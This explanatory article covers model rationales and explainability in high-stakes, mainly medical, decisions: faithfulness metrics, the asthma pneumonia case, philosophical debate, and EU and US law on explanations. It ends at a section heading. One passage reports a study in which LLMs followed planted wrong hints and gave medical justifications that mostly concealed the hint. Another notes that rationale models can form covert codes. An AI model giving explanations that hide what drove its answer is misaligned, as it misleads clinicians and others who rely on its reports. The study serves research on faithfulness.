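# Explanations for High-Stakes Model Decisions and the Cost of Labelling Rationales

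## What is a rationale, and how does a model learn to give one?

In machine learning, a rationale is the evidence or the reasons that a person or a model gives for one particular answer. Take a model that reads hospital notes and names the main diagnosis. Suppose it receives this fictional note:

> Man, 71, high blood pressure. Three days of fever and productive cough. Crackles at the right lung base. Chest X-ray shows consolidation in the right lower lobe. Referred by Northside Clinic.

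Crackles are a sound doctors hear through a stethoscope, and consolidation means that fluid has filled part of the lung. One version of the model outputs only "pneumonia". Another also outputs the phrases it relied on, "fever" and "consolidation in the right lower lobe". A doctor who doubts the bare answer has to reread the whole note. That takes seconds for this note, but real notes are longer. Those in MDACE, a collection in which medical coders marked the evidence for billing codes, average around 2,000 words, according to *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025).

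The model's answer is called its prediction. The model learned to make predictions from training examples, each of which pairs a past note with the correct answer, called the label. Hospitals often have labels already because staff routinely record diagnoses and billing codes, but staff rarely record which phrases led them to a code. If someone later marks those phrases in the note and stores them with the example, the example also has a human rationale.

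The two phrases in the pneumonia case form an extractive rationale, which consists of words or passages selected from the input. A free-text rationale consists of new sentences, such as "Fever together with fluid in one lobe suggests an infection of the lung." In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of datasets of human explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) call extractive rationales "highlights", partly because "rationale" implies human-like intent. They also show that highlights cannot always supply the reason for an answer. In one of their examples, the task is to decide whether a dog running on a track contradicts the statement that it runs around its yard. The free-text reason is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard, a fact that appears in neither sentence.

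Hospital notes can be annotated with both kinds of rationale. For *DiReCT* (2024), a dataset of clinical notes, nine physicians extracted the observations behind each diagnosis and wrote down why each one supports it. In *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave two models the full report along with either sentences copied from it or ready-made statements such as "There is injection equipment reported on-scene." The models' predictions scored about 0.02 and 0.06 higher with the copied sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Different systems produced the two kinds of rationale, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying.

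Rationales also differ in whether they come before or after the prediction. In some models, one part selects words as the rationale, and a second part predicts from those words alone. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, replace every unselected word with zeros so that the second part cannot use it. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the prediction. One common method, LIME, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the changes in its output. This gives each word a score, which software can display as a heat map. Dai and Goebel say post-hoc methods are popular because they are convenient, but warn that the words with high scores may not be the ones that mattered to the prediction.

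A built-in rationale is safer in this respect, but the guarantee covers only which words the second part received, not why the first part chose them. Dai and Goebel acknowledge that the two parts can develop a covert code in which the choice of words signals the answer. The guarantee also disappears if the predicting part sees the whole text as well, as it did in the best system of Gupta and colleagues. When they supplied the extracted sentences alone, neither of their models did better than it had from the report alone.

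### Plausible and faithful rationales

A rationale is plausible if people find it convincing or if it matches what annotators marked. It is faithful if it shows what the model relied on for its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

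Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, deliberately produced explanations of this sort. They gave 100 medical exam questions to three models from 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5) and added a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. The researchers searched for mentions with a fixed set of text patterns, which could miss subtle ones. Even so, most of these explanations gave medical reasons for an answer that the added line had produced.

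A rationale can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose the pneumonia model had highlighted "Northside Clinic" because most of the patients that clinic referred in the training data had pneumonia. No doctor would accept that as a reason. Dai and Goebel describe a similar case, in which a hospital's name in a radiology report leads to a prediction of cancer. They defend the rationale because it reflects what the model learned from biased data and warns the reader that the prediction may be unreliable. A plausible rationale would have hidden the problem.

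Nobody can establish that a rationale is faithful by finding it sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Better user performance does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness.

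### Sufficient and comprehensive rationales

A rationale is sufficient if it supports the answer on its own, even if it leaves out other evidence, and comprehensive if it contains all the evidence. Wiegreffe and Marasović illustrate the difference with a review that calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the reviewer won't waste any more words on it. The quoted phrase is sufficient for the label "negative" but not comprehensive, because the remark about wasting words is also negative.

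People who mark evidence often stop when they have enough. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025), which studies the standard codes hospitals use for diagnoses, compares MDACE with a newer dataset whose annotators marked evidence more fully. MDACE has about 1.2 marked passages per code, and the newer dataset has about 2.4. Incomplete marking is a problem when researchers use human rationales to grade a model. If the coder marked only the X-ray finding and the model also highlights the cough, the grader will count good evidence as a mistake.

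Two widely used measures apply the same pair of ideas to the model itself, and they need no human rationale. They come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give rationales. Write m(x) for the probability that the model assigns to its predicted answer after reading the full text x, and let r be the rationale. Then:

- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
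- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model lost confidence when the rationale was removed, so the rationale mattered. Sufficiency should be low, which means the model was nearly as confident with the rationale alone as with the full text.

Suppose the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.92 on the full note. Without "fever" and "consolidation in the right lower lobe", the probability drops to 0.55, so comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.55 = 0.37. With only those two phrases, the probability is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07. The rationale is close to sufficient but far from comprehensive, because the cough and crackles that remain in the note also suggest pneumonia. The table adds three other rationales for the same prediction, also with made-up probabilities.

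| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, consolidation | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Fever, cough | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Fever, cough, crackles, consolidation | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| High blood pressure | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.84 |

The negative score in the last row means the model became slightly more confident without the phrase, which suggests that the phrase was not a reason for the prediction. Longer rationales tend to do well on both measures, and a model that highlighted the entire note would get a perfect sufficiency score of zero, so comparisons have to control for length. When a method scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues either keep only as many top-scoring words as people marked on average in that dataset, or average the results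 over several fixed lengths.

In the first two rows, the two measures disagree about which rationale is more faithful, which is a harder problem. "Fever, consolidation" scores better on sufficiency, and "fever, cough" scores better on comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur even when both rationales have the same length. They consider neither measure the correct one. A reader may take a rationale to mean that the prediction depends on these words, or that these words are enough to support it. These are different claims about the model, so the evaluator has to decide which one the rationale's use requires.

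The scores can also differ from what people would mark. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention weights, which are numbers inside a neural network that control how much each word contributes to the next step of the computation. Attention matched the human rationales better, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 on a scale from 0 to 1. But LIME did better on comprehensiveness, one measure of faithfulness, scoring 0.187 against 0.129.

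The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that neither formula fits free-text rationales. The sentences in such a rationale were never in the note, so they can't be deleted from it. Researchers can still delete the findings that the rationale cites and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi and colleagues asked their models to quote the passage of the question behind each step of reasoning, then blanked out one passage at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test with six models and 150 questions. In one case, a newborn had a heart defect and unusual facial features, and the model cited both. Deleting the heart defect changed its answer, but deleting the facial features did not. Across all the questions, 23.3% of the cited concepts affected the answer.

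These low figures are weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than they appear. If four findings point to pneumonia, removing any one of them should not change the diagnosis, even when the model used all four. Bolla and colleagues found that removals changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones, and they suspect that the models reach correct answers by shortcuts. But easy cases tend to have overlapping evidence, which would produce the same pattern. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, since removals changed the answer most often where a model's answers already varied from one run to the next. The hint experiment is more convincing because the researchers knew what had changed the answer.

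### Learning with and without human rationales

Supervised rationalization trains a model to produce rationales by showing it human ones. Each training example contains the note, the label and the phrases that a doctor marked, and training corrects the model both for a wrong diagnosis and for highlighting the wrong phrases. In unsupervised rationalization, the model gets only the notes and the labels. Training favours short selections that still lead to the right diagnosis, but nobody marks which phrases to select, so the model may select any phrase that happens to predict the label, including the name of the clinic. Human rationales encourage a model to give plausible rationales, but they cannot teach it to give faithful ones because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, nobody can supply the correct answer about what a model relied on.

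The case for the unsupervised approach rests on two premises from *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016). The first is that people must be able to verify and understand the basis of a prediction in fields such as medicine, where predictions drive decisions about treatment. The second is that in most practical applications a model must learn to give rationales without labelled examples of the right ones. The paper offers both premises as motivation and cites no evidence for either. Its experiments used beer reviews and questions from a software forum, where little depends on the prediction.

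Besides requiring reasons, the first premise assumes that a rationale lets someone verify a prediction, which a plausible but unfaithful rationale does not do.

The second premise depends on how much human rationales cost and how useful they are. DeYoung and colleagues started from the opposite assumption and supplied human rationales with their training data, though they accept that such rationales will not always exist. Gupta and colleagues had none for their overdose project. All 9,263 of their reports had a label, and for about 60% of them experts had also recorded which warning signs were present, but nobody had marked the supporting passages in any report.

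## Why might an accurate prediction not be enough?

Lei and colleagues assumed that people must be able to verify a medical prediction. Others hold that if a model has a good enough record, its predictions don't need to be checked case by case. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus and no trend over time.

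An accuracy figure is an average over past cases. A doctor cannot tell from it whether the model is right about the current patient, or whether the model will stay accurate once hospitals act on its predictions. The figure also doesn't establish who is responsible for a mistake, or give a patient anything to dispute. People have used each of these gaps to argue for explanations.

### Catching errors in single cases

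Suppose the pneumonia model highlights "consolidation in the right lower lobe" in a note that reads "no consolidation in the right lower lobe". A doctor who sees the rationale can find the mistake in seconds, without rereading the whole note. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the main merits of explanations.

A reader who can reject a model's wrong answers can also reject its right ones. Suppose a model is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a reader who uses its reasons catches half of the 50 errors, gaining 25 correct answers. Wrongly rejecting 25 of the 950 correct answers, or about 2.6%, would cancel that gain. A reader who wrongly rejects more than 25 would do better to accept every answer.

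In general, let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the reader catches, and w the share of its correct answers that the reader wrongly rejects. Then:

- final accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c
- the reader improves on the model only if w < c(1 − a)/a

The table applies this to three models, with a reader who always catches half of the errors.

| Model's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors caught | Wrongful rejections that cancel the gain |
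|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 25 of 950 (2.6%) |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 5 of 990 (0.5%) |

The better the model, the less room the reader has for mistakes.

These figures are based on the assumptions that all errors are equally harmful and that every justified override yields the right answer. Neither is always true. If each of the model's errors were ten times as harmful as a wrongful rejection, the reader of the 95% model could reject up to 250 correct answers, or 26%, before doing net harm. But a doctor who sees that "pneumonia" is wrong may replace it with another wrong diagnosis. If only 15 of the 25 overrides lead to the right one, and all errors are equally harmful, the limit falls to 15 of 950, or 1.6%.

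Doctors also overrule models that give no reasons, so a fair test of the reasons compares the same doctor with and without them. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, a doctor who sees no reasons catches 15 errors and wrongly rejects 40 correct answers, a net loss of 25. With reasons, the doctor catches 25 errors and wrongly rejects 20 correct answers, a net gain of 5. The reasons then add 30 correct answers, 20 of them because the doctor wrongly rejects fewer.

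Only trials can show whether real explanations have this effect, and some suggest the opposite. Amann and colleagues cite experiments in which people found it harder to spot wrong predictions when the model was transparent, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

### Models that are right for the wrong reason

A model can predict past cases well and still be dangerous to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known example from a large American project of the mid-1990s. Its goal was to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about the patient a fixed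 weight. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

The project also trained a system that learned if-then rules, which was less accurate than the networks but which people could read. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American scientific society AAAS, that the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule at their next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their risk fell below average. Caruana (2017) added in a later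 lecture that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

The rule described the records correctly but was an unsafe guide to admission. A hospital that followed it would send asthma patients home because earlier asthma patients had survived in intensive care. Testing the model on held-back records would not have exposed the danger, since those patients had received the same care. Records from another hospital would not have helped either if its doctors treated asthma the same way.

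The networks had learned from the same data, so the researchers assumed they had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew how to remove that pattern, for example by retraining without the asthma patients. They rejected the networks anyway because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive care, in which case a network might recommend sending them home too. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

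Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and recorded 46 facts about each. About 11% of the patients had died. This time the team used a GA2M, a type of model that adds up separate scores for single facts and for some pairs of facts:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Log-odds are another way of writing a probability. β₀ is the baseline, each x is a fact such as age or temperature, and each f is a graph that converts facts into a score. A person can therefore look at each graph and see what it contributes. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 point to the log-odds, which raises the predicted risk to at least 23% if the other scores are zero.

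The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. The researchers could delete it, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. They also found lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. They suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive treatment, but left that for further investigation.

The philosopher Alex London disputes the usual moral of this story in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that the model looks biased only to someone who expected it to predict the risk of death without current treatment. With records of each patient's treatment, even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He is right that the model learned what its training data contained. But somebody first had to notice that the treatment records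 were missing and that they mattered, and people on the project noticed because they could read a rule.

Image models can take similar shortcuts. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from CHAI, a British research group on causality in healthcare AI, describes a model that correctly classified a brain scan as showing a tumour. A post-hoc tool called ReX indicated that the model had used the eyeball instead of the tumour. CHAI calls this a common flaw in brain-imaging models. It led developers to adopt "skull stripping", the digital removal of features such as eyes and skulls before training. The correct classification did not reveal the flaw, and the evidence for it depends on ReX having correctly identified the pixels the model used.

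In both cases, developers benefited most from an explanation, because they could find a fault once and repair it for every later patient. This is a good argument for inspecting a model before hospitals use it, but a weaker one for showing doctors a rationale with every prediction.

### Responsibility for the decision

A doctor who follows a model's advice is still responsible for the result. BMJ Future Health (2026) considers a doctor who doubts a model's output on a thyroid scan. Accepting the output could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. A doctor who overrides it must justify skipping the biopsy in writing, and risks liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the model was right. If the model gives no reasons, the doctor has nothing to weigh against their own judgement. One author quoted by Blackman and Veerapen calls such a disagreement "rationally irresolvable" when the model is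 a black box, meaning that people cannot follow its workings. Others fear that doctors will follow the model to protect themselves.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor's responsibility is to decide well, and that good decisions can have bad outcomes. A doctor consults the model along with the examination, the test results and everything else known about the patient, and can defend the decision on those grounds. They compare a black-box model to clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations are based on expert opinion without direct evidence, yet doctors weigh them responsibly every day. They reject the more common comparison with MRI scanners because the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics.

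The reply works when the other evidence is strong enough to decide the case. It is less convincing when the model may have found something the doctor missed, which is one of the main reasons to buy such a model. If a scan looks normal to the doctor but the model predicts cancer, all of the doctor's own reasons are against acting. The only reason to act is the model's record, and the doctor has to decide how far that record applies to this patient.

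Responsibility also includes preventing future mistakes. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that this is harder when nobody knows why a model erred. The cause is sometimes obvious, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon, with its similar shape and colour, for an orange traffic light. Buijsman also concedes that knowing the cause may not help engineers fix the model, since they can do little to a neural network beyond retraining it with other data. Newer methods that locate and alter the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour may change that, though the alterations can have unintended effects.

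### Whether the patient can understand or contest it

Some philosophers argue that explanations matter for the sake of the person the decision affects. Chan, whom Buijsman quotes, holds that doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment to respect a patient's dignity and autonomy. A patient who does not know why a doctor recommends surgery may be in a poor position to accept or refuse it.

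Blackman and Veerapen think that requiring explanations holds AI to a higher standard than the rest of medicine. Doctors have to tell patients about the risks and benefits of a treatment, but they have never had to explain how it works. By some estimates, up to two in three patients have a symptom for which doctors give them no biomedical explanation. Doctors also make some diagnoses by ruling out all the alternatives, and patients consent to treatment on that basis. This last comparison supports their case less than it seems to, because a doctor who has ruled out the alternatives can say what they were and which tests excluded them, and the patient can ask for another test. A patient given only a prediction doesn't have this information to question.

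Contesting a decision is different from consenting to one. Buijsman points out that someone who thinks the decision-maker used the wrong data needs only to see the data, while someone who accepts the data but disputes the conclusion needs to know the reasoning. Publishing a system's goals, error rates and known biases helps people object to the system as a whole, but it does little for someone who thinks the system was wrong about them.

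Explanations matter most when helping one patient means another goes without. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fair allocation of scarce medical resources requires them. HealthExec reports that Babic and colleagues think the benefits of explaining medical AI are overstated, but would still give up some accuracy for fairness if a hospital had more kidney patients than dialysis machines. They would use a model that people can read, with procedures fixed in advance.

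Da Silva rejects the argument from justice on two readings. If justice requires people to know how the AI works, this demand has the same problems as other calls for explainability. If justice requires only a reason for using AI in a given area of life, a hospital can give one without explaining how the model works. But such a reason may not answer the patient who was refused dialysis. That patient may accept the hospital's use of AI and still want to know why someone else ranked higher.

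### The case for validation instead

London's main argument is that medicine has always relied on treatments that worked before anyone knew how. Its knowledge of causes is, in his words, "in its infancy", and practical experience often comes before theory. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, give the examples of aspirin, which doctors prescribed without knowing exactly how it worked, and citrus fruit, which protected sailors from scurvy before anyone could explain why.

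Theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. London notes that only a series of clinical trials showed the theory to be false. An explanation can give a doctor the same unwarranted confidence. Choosing a less accurate model because it comes with explanations also harms patients, because some go undiagnosed and others undergo needless tests.

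A careful defender of this position requires more than accuracy. Durán and Jongsma, whose account Buijsman discusses, ask for a reliable process, and they count expert knowledge towards reliability. A system that scored faces for criminality would fail this standard even if it did well on a test, because experts know that face shape does not indicate crime. The standard would have helped with the asthma rule only after someone had discovered that the model used it.

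The analogy with drugs has limits. Pierce and colleagues cite Véliz's observation that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. A model that performs well in training may also fail in use. Blackman and Veerapen quote an author who describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training. In a hospital in Thailand, however, poor lighting produced many images that the model could not grade, and explaining each output would not have made those images gradable. Blackman and Veerapen answer that this is a fault in the model and its data, which developers can reveal by being open about their testing.

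Validation also requires agreement on what the model predicts. Pierce and colleagues describe a review in which models for acute kidney injury, a sudden decline in kidney function, used 44 different definitions of the condition. Two models with the same accuracy could be predicting different things, and a doctor would not know which treatment to give in response. Pierce and colleagues therefore insist on clear definitions. Once those are in place, they consider accuracy sufficient for treating today's patient and value causal explanations mainly for improving the care of future patients.

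Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) add a technical objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. Even if doctors ought to have explanations, current methods are unlikely to give them what they need for an individual patient. For example, a heat map that highlights the lower right lung shows where the important pixels are but not what the model found there, which may have been consolidation, the edge of the heart or a difference in brightness. The doctor has to guess, and will probably assume it was whatever a doctor would have looked for. The map then seems to confirm the diagnosis, although it has only indicated a region. Post-hoc methods also only approximate the model, and nobody can be sure that the approximation is good for the patient in question.

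Ghassemi and colleagues think the better protection is thorough testing across many different populations, with evidence that patients do better and that marginalised groups do not lose out. They do not want to abandon explanations altogether. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. An auditor can compare hundreds of explanations and check whether the same feature, such as an eyeball, keeps recurring, whereas a doctor has only one heat map for one patient. The researchers' objection is therefore strong against using heat maps to catch single errors, but very weak against using them to find models that are right for the wrong reason.

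### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin agrees that post-hoc explanations are untrustworthy, but in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) she argues that developers should instead build models that people can read, so that no separate explanation is necessary. A post-hoc explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be the same model, so any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user has no way of knowing where.

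Rudin also denies that black boxes are necessarily more accurate, and the pneumonia data support her. The readable GA2M had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, which puts them roughly level with the GA2M. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, with models trained on data from almost 200,000 patients. On that task, the GA2M and the best of the less readable models both had an AUC of 0.783.

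These results come from tables of named facts such as age and temperature. People can easily understand a graph for each fact, but not a graph for each pixel of an X-ray. Even a model built on tables can be too large to read in full. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, so the researchers showed only the six that contributed most to each patient's risk. The six graphs show those contributions exactly but leave out the rest of the model.

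Blackman and Veerapen argue against Rudin that readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model can equal the best model overall but never surpass it. They conclude that a demand for explainability carries a "non-negative performance cost". This is true, but the loss may be zero. Developers also never choose from all possible models. They have limited data, and restricting the choice of model can prevent it from learning chance patterns in the training data. The loss therefore has to be measured in each application, and Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between explainability and accuracy.

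### From accurate predictions to good outcomes

Buijsman argues that even if only outcomes matter, accuracy is not enough. A person has to act on the prediction, and may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen, for example, recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests from the phone call. Amann and colleagues describe an AI system that listened to the calls and detected more cases, faster. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts rarely acted on them adequately, and did not detect significantly more cases than dispatchers who received none. Amann and colleagues suggest that the dispatchers did not trust the system because it raised many false alarms and gave no reasons. The trial shows that accuracy was not enough, but it cannot show which of these two problems mattered, so it does not establish that explanations would have been enough.

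Buijsman admits that common explanation methods have done little to improve decisions in experiments, but argues that participants did not come to understand the models any better, so the experiments provide little evidence about the value of real understanding. This is a reasonable defence of the ideal of understanding a model, but it does not support buying the explanation tools that exist, and it makes his claim hard to test until better ones exist.

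He proposes using opaque models for different tasks. He describes a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests possible diagnoses and further tests without predicting whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor then decides from test results that any colleague can understand. In a Swedish breast-screening study, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, and a flag from either sent the woman for follow-up. At a health insurer, a model approved the easy claims and passed the rest to employees, who judged them without seeing its output. In each arrangement, a person can explain the final diagnosis or refusal without explaining the model. The screening example fits less well because a woman recalled on the AI's flag alone cannot learn why it flagged her, though she does get further tests before anyone makes a diagnosis.

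Blackman and Veerapen reach a partly similar conclusion. They find the case against black boxes that decide alone compelling, but they accept black boxes that advise a human. They rely on the doctor to weigh the model's advice properly, whereas Buijsman doubts that people can do this when they receive only an answer and an accuracy score. He concedes that the argument from outcomes no longer counts against an opaque system if it produces better results in practice despite these difficulties.

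### Faithful explanations and reasons that people can check

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that a post-hoc explanation can be useful even if it does not reproduce the black box's exact reasoning. It may give users a better practical understanding of the system, make doctors and AI more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. Whether these benefits are enough depends on the purpose of the explanation.

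To catch an error in a single case, a doctor needs reasons they can check against the patient's record. If the model cites consolidation and the X-ray shows it, the consolidation is evidence of pneumonia whether or not the model used it. Sounding right is not enough, as the experiment by Afolabi and colleagues showed with medical arguments for planted wrong answers. The doctor also needs to see the evidence against the diagnosis, which a rationale chosen to support the answer may leave out.

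Finding a model that is right for the wrong reason requires a faithful explanation. If the pneumonia researchers had received a plausible list of risk factors that omitted asthma, they might have put the networks into use.

Responsibility requires two kinds of explanation. A doctor at the bedside can justify a decision with checkable medical evidence, but an investigator who wants to know why the model failed needs a faithful account of what it did. Confusing the two is risky. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations (2025)* argues that current methods are better understood as giving the causes of an output than the reasons for it, and that users who mistake causes for reasons may rely on the system too much.

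A person contesting a decision needs an explanation that is faithful to whatever decided the case. If a doctor or loan officer judged the case independently, the reasons to challenge are that professional's, but if the model's score settled it, the person needs to know what produced the score. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that her income was too low when the model had relied on her postcode. She may spend a year raising her income and be refused again.

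## Where does the law require reasons for a decision?

Lenders in the United States must tell applicants the actual reasons for refusing them credit, so a bank that gave the wrong reason would be breaking the law. In the European Union, a rejected applicant could demand an explanation under data protection law. Patients have weaker rights. The American rule on medical software concerns what a clinician can review, and the European rights mostly do not cover a diagnosis that a doctor makes with a model's help.

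| Rule | Who explains, and to whom | What they must explain | Model's workings or one decision? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation responsible for an automated decision, to the person concerned | How it used their data to reach the result | Both, in outline | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using a high-risk system, to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | One decision | Start date unclear |
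| US exemption for medical decision-support software | The developer, to the clinician | The basis of the recommendations | Both | In force, with FDA guidance from January 2026 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The lender, to the applicant | The specific, principal reasons for refusal | One decision | In force |

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Article 22 permits them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not mention explanations, but Article 15(1)(h) lets the person request "meaningful information about the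 logic involved".

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice set out what this phrase requires. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, and argued that trade secrecy protected everything else.

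An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so CK sued again. The second court appointed an expert, who recommended giving her the data about her, the mathematical formula and the value she had received for each factor. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the same formula had produced over a year, so that she could check her own.

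The CJEU agreed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", but it held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to provide one. However complex the model, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

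A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets must hand the information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access in such cases, but the CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance.

The duty to give reasons can fall on the company that calculates a score even when another company acts on it. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

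The right to an explanation of solely automated decisions helps patients less, because a clinician usually makes the final decision. Ankolekar (2026) points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that the human oversight meant to protect patients may therefore weaken their claim to an explanation. A patient could cite the SCHUFA case to argue that a doctor who always follows a model draws strongly on its output, but that case was about credit scores.

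### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers some decisions that the GDPR misses. Its *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk systems. The right therefore applies even when a person makes the final decision. The organisation must give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

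Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. If a bank's software refuses a loan automatically, the applicant would use the GDPR. If a loan officer weighs the software's score with other evidence before refusing, Article 86 may apply instead. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, has published an opinion piece arguing that the Article 86 right may have limited practical impact alongside the GDPR.

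Article 86 also covers only some of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The annex includes credit scoring, recruitment and emergency patient triage, but not diagnosis in general. Diagnostic software often counts as high-risk because EU law regulates it as a medical device, but that puts it under Annex I, which Article 86 does not cover. As worded, Article 86 applies to triage and to decisions about eligibility for public healthcare, but not to most diagnoses, so it only partly supports Ankolekar's description of the Act as a new legal basis for patients to demand transparency about AI in their care.

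It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the delay covers only three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its face it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rule that classifies Annex III uses as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk until December 2027, and an applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring. Neither the amended timetable nor the recital explaining the delay addresses this conflict.

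### The American exemption for medical software

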